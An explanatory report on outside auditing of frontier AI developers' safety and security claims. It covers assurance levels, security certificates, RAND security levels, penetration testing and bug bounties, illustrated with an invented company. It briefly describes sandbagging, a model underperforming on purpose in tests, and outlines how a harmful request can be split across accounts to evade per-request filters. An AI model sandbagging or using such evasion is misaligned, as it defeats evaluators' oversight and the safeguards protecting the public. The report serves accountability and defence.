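# Independent verification of frontier AI companies' safety and security claims

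## What the companies claim and what checking a claim involves

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a handful of others. With a major release, they usually publish a system card, a document describing what the model can do, how the company tested it and what protections it has. Customers, insurers and legislators rely on these descriptions but can't check most of them, because test logs, model internals and security arrangements are confidential. Some of that secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a safeguard can help people get around it. Independent verification is meant to allow claims to be checked while this material stays confidential. Qualified outsiders examine the material and publish a conclusion that everyone else can use.

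Official interest in independent evaluators grew quickly in 2026. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September in favour of standards for independent evaluators, and nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. Earlier in the year, AI agents being tested for hacking ability had attacked real business and government websites, and the heads of leading AI companies then committed to third-party evaluations of their models. The value of such an evaluation depends first on what the company has claimed.

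### Claims about a model, a safeguard or the company

Some claims concern the model itself, typically that it lacks a dangerous ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, gives an example of how an evaluator might report on such a claim: after three weeks of testing, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This is much weaker than saying that the system cannot do so, which no number of failed attempts can prove, even though one success would disprove it. When an attempt fails, the model may lack the skill, the testers may not have known how to draw it out, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testing therefore gives only a lower bound on how badly the model can behave.

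When a company can no longer claim that its model lacks a dangerous ability, it often claims instead that safeguards keep people from using that ability. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explained that if a model appears very capable at hacking or biology, the developer may make it decline certain tasks for the general public. Whether such a safeguard works depends on the attacker, since a teenager and a state intelligence service will get different results from the same filter. To check the claim, an evaluator needs a threat model, which describes the attacker's skill, time and resources. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, neither companies nor evaluators typically published substantive threat models.

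Companies also make claims about their own organisation, such as that they protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, or that staff followed the release procedure. For example, in late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document at the White House. NPR reported that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing safety practices. Checking whether a company kept that promise requires documents, logs and conversations with staff, because questioning a chatbot can't establish it.

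The "or" in that pledge matters, because auditors and evaluators do different work.

### Verification, evaluation and audit

Verification means confirming whether a specific claim or commitment is true, for example by checking the figure a company gave for the computing power used in a training run. Evaluation means measuring or characterising something, such as how often a model helps with a forbidden request, whether or not the company has claimed anything about it. An audit may draw on both. It is a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party, who must go beyond reporting a score and state whether information is accurate or whether the company meets a standard.

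Much outside work on AI companies has scored them without verifying their claims, and the companies are partly responsible. Brundage and colleagues observe that claims about safeguards are often vague, and company safety policies often set a very high threshold for unacceptable risk, so there is little precise enough to verify.

An invented company shows what the full procedure involves. Larkfield sells a model called Lark-4 through a chat application, and its system card carries the sentence: "Lark-4 will not write working exploit code for members of the public." (Exploit code is a program that uses a flaw in other software to break in.)

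The auditor first establishes which version of Lark-4 the claim covers, behind which filters and in which product. The auditor also establishes whether "working" means that the code runs against a laboratory target or against a patched commercial server. A contract between the auditor and the company sets the scope, the objectives and who is responsible for what.

The next step is to set the criterion, the result that would count as passing. Auditors can take criteria from law, international standards, industry practice or the company's own commitments, though no universally accepted set exists for frontier AI. The parties can write the criterion down before any testing, for example that the claim fails if skilled testers succeed in more than one attempt in a hundred. Scientists call this pre-registration, and it is meant to stop anyone from choosing the threshold after seeing the results.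 Brundage and colleagues would let the auditor choose the metrics, because an auditor who only validates the company's preferred test is checking less than readers will assume.

The evidence might include access to the released product, a copy of the model with its filters switched off, logs of blocked requests and the record of the decision to release. It might also include a signed statement from Larkfield's head of engineering that the test copy matches the product. The auditor accepts this statement, called an attestation, without checking it directly. If Larkfield refuses to show something without an adequate reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors already do.

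Suppose the testers make 300 attempts and all of them fail. The true success rate is then below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, so Larkfield passes. But the calculation assumes that future attackers resemble the testers, so it doesn't cover an attacker who is more patient or knows another trick. The auditor therefore has to check whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure (construct validity) and whether its conditions resemble real use (ecological validity). The auditor must also keep the test questions out of Larkfield's training data. One precaution is to plant recognisable marker text among the questions, so that a later model's familiarity with the text would reveal a leak.

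The conclusion must then state its limits: Lark-4 met the criterion in the configuration tested, during the weeks of the audit. Before the conclusion becomes final, Larkfield may correct factual errors, and its objections go into the record. Larkfield may also fix the problems the auditor found before anything is published. This is clearly good for safety, but outside readers may then learn only about the company's condition after the fixes.

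The last step is the report. Brundage and colleagues want it to set out the scope and exclusions, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning, and the recommended fixes. Larkfield's board gets the full text, and the public gets a summary with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

"Level of assurance" is an accounting term. Limited assurance means that the auditor carried out a limited check and found nothing glaring. Reasonable assurance means that the auditor gathered enough evidence to affirm the claim itself, though even that isn't a guarantee. The public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise much less, a difference accountants call the expectations gap. The January 2026 proposal is largely an attempt to prevent the same gap around AI.

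### The proposal and its authors

The proposal appeared together with a new organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Fortune (2026) reported that Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and left in October 2024, announced the institute on 15 January 2026. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a non-profit think tank trying to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". It had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, employees of leading AI companies, and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator.

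The 48 listed authors did not all endorse every claim in the paper. Several work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI models, and two work at the AI Underwriting Company. The authors therefore have first-hand experience of this work, but some of their employers would get more business if companies or legislators adopted the plan. That financial interest is a reason to read the cost and readiness estimates with some care. It doesn't affect the definitions, which anyone can judge on their merits.

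Brundage and colleagues use the term "frontier AI auditing" for verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. This requires "deep, secure access to non-public information". The evaluation is included because a company could otherwise pass by claiming very little. For example, an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company thought about safety before a release, but nobody would learn anything useful from that.

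Auditors would cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security failures, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. The authors compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The list covered every case except those that didn't involve a frontier system (self-driving cars, for example) or didn't cause very significant harm. The list leaves out slow structural change, such as people losing skills they no longer practise.

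The auditor would examine the company as a whole, covering its models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who decides what and whether staff follow the written procedures. Hardware matters because large training runs need large numbers of chips, so an auditor who can account for how the company used its chips can work out the maximum size of any model it hasn't disclosed.

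Under the proposal, auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, since it changes slowly. New releases and serious incidents would trigger separate reviews, and automated monitoring would track whatever changes from day to day. A conclusion would lapse or drop to a lower grade once the conditions behind it no longer held. Lead auditors would own no shares in the company, and their fee would not depend on the result. The harder question of who should pay them is left to further research.

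Their eight recommendations include a supervisory body for auditors, an accreditation scheme, legal protection for good-faith testing, and audit requirements in government purchasing. They also want governments to settle whether ordinary insurance policies cover AI harms, because an insurer who carries the risk has a reason to ask for an audit. The remaining recommendations are to fund research, independent scrutiny of the auditors' work, and early trials of the most demanding kinds of audit.

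### The four AI Assurance Levels

The grades of audit are the most concrete part of the plan. With black-box access, an auditor can send a model inputs and read its outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives a full view, including the weights. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Each level in the table includes the information provided at the levels above it.

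| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor does | Readiness (forecast of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents; attestations about training | Runs private tests for dangerous capabilities; makes limited attempts to break the safeguards; reviews documents; interviews key staff about governance | Achievable now |
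| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; safety cases; past incidents; staff from several departments | Repeats a sample of the company's own tests; attacks the safeguards at length; looks for sandbagging; checks that the audited model is the deployed one; compares written procedure with practice | Early to mid-2026, given investment in protocols and methods |
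| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years for the lead auditor | White-box access to all models; training data; internal safety and security communications; authority to examine any system or decision | Monitors models, deployments and computing use automatically; reviews major decisions as they happen; studies model internals in depth | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; full organisational access for several independently selected teams; inspections at short notice | Verifies hardware cryptographically; takes sample chips apart to look for tampering; offers rewards to whistleblowers; attacks the verification tools themselves | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

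The main division between the levels is that audits up to AAL-2 look for error, while those from AAL-3 up also look for deception. At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. In three weeks, the auditor can find dangerous abilities that show under standard tests, or a glaring mismatch between policy and paperwork, but not intentional concealment. Brundage and colleagues concede that some professions wouldn't call this an audit at all. They count the research organisation METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report among the earliest examples.

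An auditor at AAL-2 relies mainly on direct evidence and can catch negligence, or a company that published only its favourable test results. These problems account for much of what goes wrong in ordinary organisations. But the auditor still assumes that the sampled areas represent the rest and that nobody is actively lying, so would miss a hidden training run. In the paper's glossary, this level corresponds to reasonable assurance, and the top two levels go beyond it.

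At AAL-3, auditors can examine everything the company does and aim to catch most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs if the accounting of computing power is good enough. They still have to trust that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 doesn't rely on either assumption, and it supposes a well-funded company that will cheat wherever it can. This standard is borrowed from arms control and is intended for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China. Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography would still go undetected.

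For the most demanding claims, showing that a company has handed over everything is much harder than analysing what it has handed over, because somebody can carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

The forecasts for AAL-3 and AAL-4 hold only if significant investment began soon after January 2026. The same paper calls AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing, so the dates look more like targets for a research programme than predictions. For immediate use, the paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

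The paper defines access to a model's written reasoning as gray-box but lists it under AAL-1, the nominally black-box level. So readers of an audit report learn more from a list of what the auditor saw than from the name of the access tier.

### A correct finding about the wrong thing

Even if it passes its three-week audit and the auditor makes no mistakes, Larkfield could still be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a part of a company, or a simplified picture of it, as if it were the whole, and they describe four ways to make this error.

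The auditor tested Lark-4 in the public application, which is Larkfield's most visible and most carefully guarded product. The audit did not cover the unfiltered version that Larkfield runs for its own researchers, which is connected to the company's code, or the variant with looser filters that it has supplied to a bank. The paper calls this portfolio blindness. It can happen without bad faith, because the best-documented system is the easiest to audit.

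Two weeks later, Larkfield's engineers add a web-search tool to the application and relax the filter because customers had complained about false alarms. The model is exactly the same, but the 300 failed attempts were made against a version of the product that no longer exists. This is called configuration drift, and it can make a finding obsolete within days in a business that constantly adjusts its software.

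Parts that are safe individually can also be unsafe in combination. A user who wants exploit code can request a program that detects a particular flaw from one account, a routine that writes data to a chosen place in memory from another, and help with debugging from a third. The filter checks each request separately, and each is harmless, but the user can then combine the results into an exploit. Academic researchers have demonstrated that a harmful task can be spread over several accounts this way, and the method has since been used in real misuse. Conversely, an auditor who tests only the bare model may overstate the danger, because a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk inside a well-controlled system.

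Finally, the application has strong authentication, limits on how fast anyone can send requests, and monitoring for abuse. But the weights of Lark-4 sit on a storage server that a contractor's account can read, and a thief who copies them can run the model without any filter. The audit report is still accurate, but the safeguards it describes don't apply to the stolen copy. The paper calls this boundary mismatch, and notes that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

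An AAL-1 auditor can avoid only some of these errors, for instance by testing the model together with its filters. At AAL-2, auditors match the audited model to the deployed one, which removes part of the drift. Audits may well not cover the researchers' unfiltered version and the storage server until AAL-3, where the default changes and everything is in scope unless someone excludes it.

That is the argument for auditing the company, which Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) took up again that April in a recorded conversation for *Scaling Laws*. But a wider scope makes measurement harder. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who works on AI evaluation and is one of the 48 authors, told NPR that moving from a single model to a whole system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variance at each step. "It's a mess," she said. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit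 that studies loss of control over AI, told the same reporters that test results are hard to apply to settings that weren't tested. A conclusion about a whole company therefore addresses the question that people care about, but it rests on less precise measurements. Interviews and records can make up for some of this, because they can establish facts such as whether a manager signed a release form without relying on statistics.

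### Private auditors under public supervision

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both for-profit and non-profit, to do most of this work. Governments could do it all themselves, and institutes in Britain and the United States already test models before release, but public agencies struggle to match industry salaries, retain specialists and keep up with a technology that changes within months. Brundage and colleagues also argue that a government that wrote the rules, inspected companies and imposed penalties would hold a great deal of power over AI, and that using private auditors would distribute some of that power.

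They also want public authorities to set minimum requirements for auditors' independence and competence, accredit or supervise the audit firms, and punish negligent or misleading audits, much as authorities do in finance. They fear a repeat of what happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The American aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts itself, and 346 people died in two crashes. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests reported undue pressure from management. The case clearly counts against self-certification, but also against any scheme in which the public supervisor knows too little to notice that checks have become lax, which could happen with private auditors too.

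Keller Scholl, an AI policy researcher, thinks AI auditors would have an incentive to be lenient if the companies they audit chose and paid them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade packages of loans, and a bank that disliked a grade could go to a more compliant agency. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* points out that the agencies had government certification and that it made no difference. He is criticising a related proposal from the non-profit Fathom, which would give certified developers partial protection from liability. Brundage and his co-authors don't propose liability protection in exchange for certification, and they warn against giving broad protection in return for shallow audits. They acknowledge, though, that the same incentive problem applies to their proposal wherever the audited company picks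 and pays its auditor.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said in September that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). If an auditor finds the hole in Larkfield's storage server, someone else still has to make Larkfield close it. The proposal agrees that auditing needs real standards and strong incentives to meet them. It also concedes that existing laws contain few such standards and generally require only that a company have some safety policy, so an auditor working from those laws may end up holding a company to rules it wrote for itself.

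Brundage and colleagues have doubts of their own about cost. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. Automation might lower these costs, though auditors may spend the savings on more computing power for testing as the stakes rise. The fees would be minor for a company like OpenAI. Finding enough people may be harder than finding the money, because Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist organisations and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people on frontier AI safety evaluation.

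The paper also warns against box-ticking. Once a measure becomes a target, people work to improve the measure rather than what it was meant to track, which is known as Goodhart's law. If auditors always run the same 300 attempts, Larkfield will learn to block those 300. Standards also take years to revise, while AI capabilities can change within months. But looser rules let companies shop around for an auditor who will give a favourable opinion. The paper therefore recommends fixing the goals, letting the methods change, and leaving room for professional judgement. American financial auditing has tried a similar mixture under a dedicated supervisor since 2002, and the supervisor's inspectors have repeatedly complained that some auditors follow the procedure but risk missing the problem.

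## Security certificates and penetration tests of model-weight protection

Outside auditing of computer security is older than outside auditing of AI safety. Accountants and certification firms have long examined how companies guard their data, and frontier AI developers already pay for these examinations because business customers ask to see the results. The developers also hire specialists to try to break into their systems. An AI company's claim that its model weights are hard to steal might therefore be the easiest of its claims for outsiders to confirm. Anthropic has published a fairly detailed version of this claim and revised it several times, so its wording can be compared with what outsiders have examined.

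### Anthropic's ASL-3 claim

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, is the company's own set of rules for handling dangerous models. It grades protection by AI Safety Level (ASL). In a May 2025 announcement, Anthropic described ASL-2 security as a defence against opportunistic attempts to steal the weights, and ASL-3 security as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers". The company first applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, before deciding whether the model needed it.

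The standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists these attackers as hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, "basic" insiders, and state-sponsored groups that attack broadly without singling out Anthropic. The list excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, roughly ten non-state groups with state-level backing that can build new attacks from undisclosed software flaws, "sophisticated" insiders, and insiders working for a foreign state.

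Anthropic defines "sophisticated" insiders by access rather than skill. The term means anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Basic insiders have no such access and cannot request it. The claim covers basic insiders but not sophisticated ones, so it leaves out the employees who would find it easiest to take the weights.

Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated the standard. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in force since March, the only insiders explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised ones. In the policy's public change log, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision to a footnote, but it removed a whole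 category of potential thieves from the claim. The same log contains a non-binding plan from October 2024 to have outside experts simulate sophisticated attacks, including attacks by insiders.

Anthropic still has some defenses against the attackers it excludes from its security claims. The company reported more than 100 new security controls in May 2025, and several of them apply to staff who work with the weights. Any employee who wants access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. These controls may well stop some of the excluded attackers, but Anthropic doesn't claim that they will.

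Another control, which Anthropic called more experimental, limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The company says its weights take up several terabytes. Copying two terabytes would take about five and a half hours at 100 megabytes per second but 23 days at one megabyte per second, giving the security team more time to notice. Anthropic called its first version preliminary and expected the limits to become low enough only "over time".

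The claim became harder to check in February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy took effect. Anthropic explained in that month's *Risk Report* that earlier versions had defined ASL-3 partly by lists of required controls, which it had found "overly rigid". It kept the goal of being highly protected against most attackers. An auditor can easily check whether a listed control exists, but must make a judgement about "highly protected". The report also summarises the protection as covering "most non-state attackers". It does not specify whether this includes untargeted attacks by state-sponsored groups, which the 2025 document had placed in scope.

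The February report still describes ten controls as current practice, with one visible redaction among them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, found that the next report also listed ten controls but redacted caveats on six of them without indicating which six. Anthropic also stated in that report that no frontier developer, including itself, could currently withstand sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of undisclosed flaws. This admission rules out the most generous reading of the ASL-3 claim.

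In May 2025 Anthropic held a SOC 2 Type II report, an ISO 27001 certificate and two related certifications. It also reported that third parties had audited the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, and that outside testers regularly attacked its systems. But Anthropic named none of these auditors and testers, and published no opinion from them on whether the ASL-3 claim was true. Outside support for the claim therefore depends largely on what the certificates cover.

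### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 examine

SOC 2 is an American reporting scheme in which an independent accounting firm examines a company's controls over its systems. The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, publishes the general criteria. Every examination covers security, and the company may add availability, confidentiality, privacy or the correct processing of data. The company's managers describe the system to be examined and state which controls they use to meet the criteria, and the auditor gives an opinion on both.

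Larkfield, the invented company from the earlier example, requires two people to approve every request to access the weights of Lark-4. For a Type I report dated 1 March, the auditor reads the procedure, looks at the approval software, and decides whether the control is suitably designed and in place on that day. The report does not cover whether staff followed the rule before that date or will follow it afterwards.

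For a Type II report, the auditor also examines whether the control worked over a period, usually between three and twelve months. Suppose Larkfield recorded 240 requests in six months and the auditor picks 25 at random. If one lacks a second approval, the report lists it as an exception. If all 25 are in order, that is some reassurance, but at 95 per cent confidence, up to about 25 of the 240 requests could still lack a second approval. Auditors combine such samples with interviews and observation. The sample has to come from a complete list of requests, but the approval software's list would omit any that bypassed it.

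ISO 27001 is an international standard for running a security programme. The company decides which parts of the organisation the programme covers, assesses the risks there, and chooses how to treat them. It must compare its choices with a catalogue of 93 controls and justify leaving any out. A certification firm first reviews the documents and then visits to see whether the programme operates as described. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller check each year. It shows that the company has a working method for finding and handling security risks. The standard does not specify how strong the defences around a particular file, such as one containing model weights, must be.

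| Check | What the outsider examines | Period | Who sets the scope | What the public usually sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Whether controls are suitably designed and in place | One date | The company | That a report exists; customers may read it under a confidentiality agreement |
| SOC 2 Type II | The same, and whether the controls worked | Usually 3 to 12 months | The company | The same, sometimes with a short public version called SOC 3 |
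| ISO 27001 | Whether a security management programme meets the standard | Three-year certificate with yearly checks | The company | A certificate with a brief statement of scope |
| Penetration test | Whether testers can break in under agreed rules | Usually days or weeks | The company and the testers | Often nothing, or a summary letter |

A SOC 2 report's scope matters most for model weights. Customers generally ask for the report to find out what happens to their own data, so a company has good reason to have it cover the product that handles that data. The weights may be outside that scope, as Lark-4's storage server was in the earlier example. Suppliers also complicate scope. Anthropic serves Claude both directly and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it requires such partners to maintain equivalent controls. A SOC 2 report may omit a supplier's controls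 and refer readers to the supplier's own report, an arrangement called the carve-out method.

These checks also rely heavily on records the company supplies. Auditors can make fabrication harder by pulling logs directly or watching an employee make a request. But a standard examination isn't a fraud investigation, so it could miss convincing false records.

Companies can refer to these standards loosely. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had achieved the certifications, but in the section on weight security in February 2026, it wrote that it had "attempted to broadly align" its programme with SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 (the AI management standard). The later wording doesn't suggest that any certificate lapsed. But it is the company's description of its own programme, and it doesn't show that an auditor tested the ten controls around the weights.

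### RAND's five security levels

Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 specifies which attackers the defences should keep out. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, defined five grades of attacker by resources and skill, and a security level to match each. The report identifies 38 distinct routes to the weights and estimates how feasible each would be for each grade of attacker, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

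| Security level | Attacker the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, largely untargeted attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state cyber organisations |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of those same organisations |

ASL-3 resembles SL3 in protecting against outside criminals but falls short of it on insiders, because Anthropic excludes staff who can reach the weights from the threats the standard covers. Anthropic does not claim that ASL-3 meets SL4 or SL5. A company at either SL2 or SL4 could hold every certificate in the earlier table, because the certificates don't measure which attackers its security can stop.

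RAND's approach is more informative, but nobody can certify it in the same way. An auditor can count approvals in a log, but to confirm SL5 they would have to know what the best-resourced intelligence services can do, including methods those services have never used in public. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) began turning the top level into a standard for AI data centres, which would give auditors something concrete to inspect. Even then, an inspector could confirm only that a company had followed the standard. The claim that this would stop a determined state's operations would still rest on expert opinion, and the paper defines SL5 only as security that "could plausibly thwart" such operations.

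The protection needed to meet each level also increases as attackers improve. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly help attackers who have few resources. If a criminal group gains abilities that only states had, a system that withstood criminals last year may no longer do so, even if the company has changed nothing. Anthropic expects the same in its August report, according to the security blogger's commentary. It adds that better safeguards give people more reason to steal the weights, because they make it harder to misuse the model through the official product. A certificate issued before these changes can't account for them.

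Besides weights, the knowledge of how to build a strong model is also worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same kind of scale to this knowledge and counts 44 routes by which it could leak. A limit on outgoing data does not stop someone from passing on an important idea in a short conversation.

Anthropic recommends stronger protection than it claims to have. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi notes that the 2026 policy names RAND's SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry and calls for defences against insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic says in the policy that it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally. Its own plans, set out in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, are public goals that it describes as "not hard commitments".

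Anthropic (2026) updated that roadmap in October. In May it had been sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, though without focusing on equally strong physical security, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It also aimed to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. Anthropic cautioned in the roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" for its existing protections against future attackers.

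### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind ties its policy more closely to RAND's scale. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework recommend a RAND security level for most of the dangerous capabilities they track, with higher levels for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations show how much security Google DeepMind thinks a model should have, but not whether the company has it. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework includes regular checks by third-party auditors among the security controls for the company's more dangerous models.

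OpenAI's SOC 2 Type II report covers its programming interface and the business versions of ChatGPT, and Google's certificates cover Google Cloud, through which it sells access to its Gemini models. These documents give buyers some evidence of how the services protect customer data. Like Anthropic's, they don't measure how well the company defends its model weights against any particular attacker.

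In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers gave Anthropic an overall C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. The index recommends that Google DeepMind set up an independent audit, and it criticises the frameworks of all the leading American companies for sometimes lacking "genuinely independent audits". The reviewers worked from public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, so a better grade reflects better disclosure and stronger commitments, and isn't evidence that anyone tested the company's protection of its model weights.

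Outsiders often have to guess which RAND security level a company has reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, gave her estimate and said the information was "not publicly stated anywhere".

### A penetration test from scope to summary

A penetration test checks security more directly than a certificate does, because someone tries to break in. Suppose Larkfield wants to know whether an intruder could reach the weights of Lark-4. Larkfield and the testing firm first agree that the test will cover the storage server, the login system and staff laptops. They exclude an outside contractor's network and the cloud provider's buildings, since the provider hasn't consented.

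Under the rules for the test, the testers get written permission, without which the work would be a crime, and a phone number to call if something breaks. They may not read customer data or disrupt the service. Larkfield places a harmless marker file beside the real weights, so a tester can succeed by reading that file instead of copying the weights. Four testers get three weeks. They start with an ordinary employee's account so that they don't spend most of that time getting initial access and have little left to examine the systems beyond it.

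In the second week the testers discover that the contractor's account can read the storage server, and they report this at once. At the end of the test they deliver eleven findings, of which they rate one critical, three serious and seven minor, each with evidence and a suggested repair. Larkfield removes the contractor's access and repairs two of the serious faults. It postpones the third repair until the next quarter because it would interrupt a training run.

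The testers return for two days and confirm that the three repairs hold. They don't repeat the original three-week test, so they would probably miss a new weakness that a repair had introduced. Larkfield then publishes a one-page letter stating that an independent firm tested the environment that stores Lark-4 and that Larkfield has resolved all critical findings.

The letter is true, but it omits that one serious fault remains, that the contractor's network was out of scope, and how long the contractor's account had been able to read the weights. The test was worthwhile because it closed a dangerous hole. Its value as public evidence depends on how much of the scope, the rules and the open findings Larkfield publishes. A company can publish the number of testers, the time they had and their starting access without helping an attacker much.

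### What 300 failures show

If the testers had instead found nothing, the earlier calculation for Lark-4's filters would apply to break-ins too. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when p is just under 1 per cent, which is where the earlier 95 per cent limit came from. Dividing three by the number of failed attempts gives approximately the same limit.

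An attacker needs to copy the weights only once, so even a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt can be unsafe if the attacker can keep trying. Over 300 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, so the attacker has about a 95 per cent chance of getting in at least once.

Larkfield might want stronger evidence, for instance that an attacker with 300 attempts would have no more than a 5 per cent chance of success. Each attempt would then need to have less than about a 0.017 per cent chance of success. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the testers would need to make roughly 17,500 attempts without success. Automated tests of a chatbot filter can include that many attempts, but four people can't make that many in three weeks.

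The calculation also assumes that break-in attempts are independent, which real ones are not. Suppose the testers tried ten different approaches 30 times each. If the outcome depends entirely on the approach, the 29 repetitions of each add no information, and the testers have ten independent failures instead of 300. The 95 per cent limit then rises from 1 per cent to about 26 per cent.

Dependence between attempts can also help the defender. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a particular lock has a flaw, and a sound lock never opens, an attacker who tries it 300 times still has a 1 per cent chance of success, far below the 95 per cent that independent attempts would give. But people learn from failed attempts and change their approach, which makes the next attempt more likely to work. So a single success rate doesn't describe the test or the attack very well.

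Penetration testers also differ from typical attackers. They stop after three weeks, obey the law, avoid damaging the service and stay away from suppliers who haven't agreed to take part. A state can wait for years, recruit an employee and save an undisclosed flaw until it is most useful. But testers may receive documents and a working account on the first day, which makes their work easier. Nobody can combine these differences into one correction factor. A clean test is therefore evidence mainly about attackers who are no better than the testers, and provides very little evidence about those whom ASL-3 excludes from its scope.

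### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report a weakness. It brings in more people and more varied methods than a test by one firm, and it can run for months. In 2025, Anthropic said that it included bounties in its programme for testing its infrastructure and ran a separate bounty for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The jailbreak bounty, first run with the bounty company HackerOne on an earlier model, tested the filters meant to block help with biological weapons, so its results don't show how well Anthropic protects its weights.

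Bounties are good at finding faults but don't reliably measure how rare they are. Companies see the successful submissions but seldom know how many people tried and gave up, or how long they spent, so they usually cannot calculate a success rate. A lack of reports may mean that the system is strong, that the reward is too small, or that people who found faults preferred to sell them. Anthropic's jailbreak bounty was also invitation-only, so the participants were a selected group.

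A 2026 comparison suggests that a bounty can be misleading when it turns up few successful attacks. Anthropic built an automated attacker and compared it with participants in its biological-weapons bounties between April and September. Across 24 combinations of eight test questions and three generations of filters, the automated attacker matched the best human submission in one and beat it in the other 23, so the human entries clearly understated what a better attacker could do. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months. The results come from Anthropic alone, which had not yet published the details. They concern filters, where an attacker can easily try again, and may not carry over to weight security.

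### Security failures in 2025 and 2026

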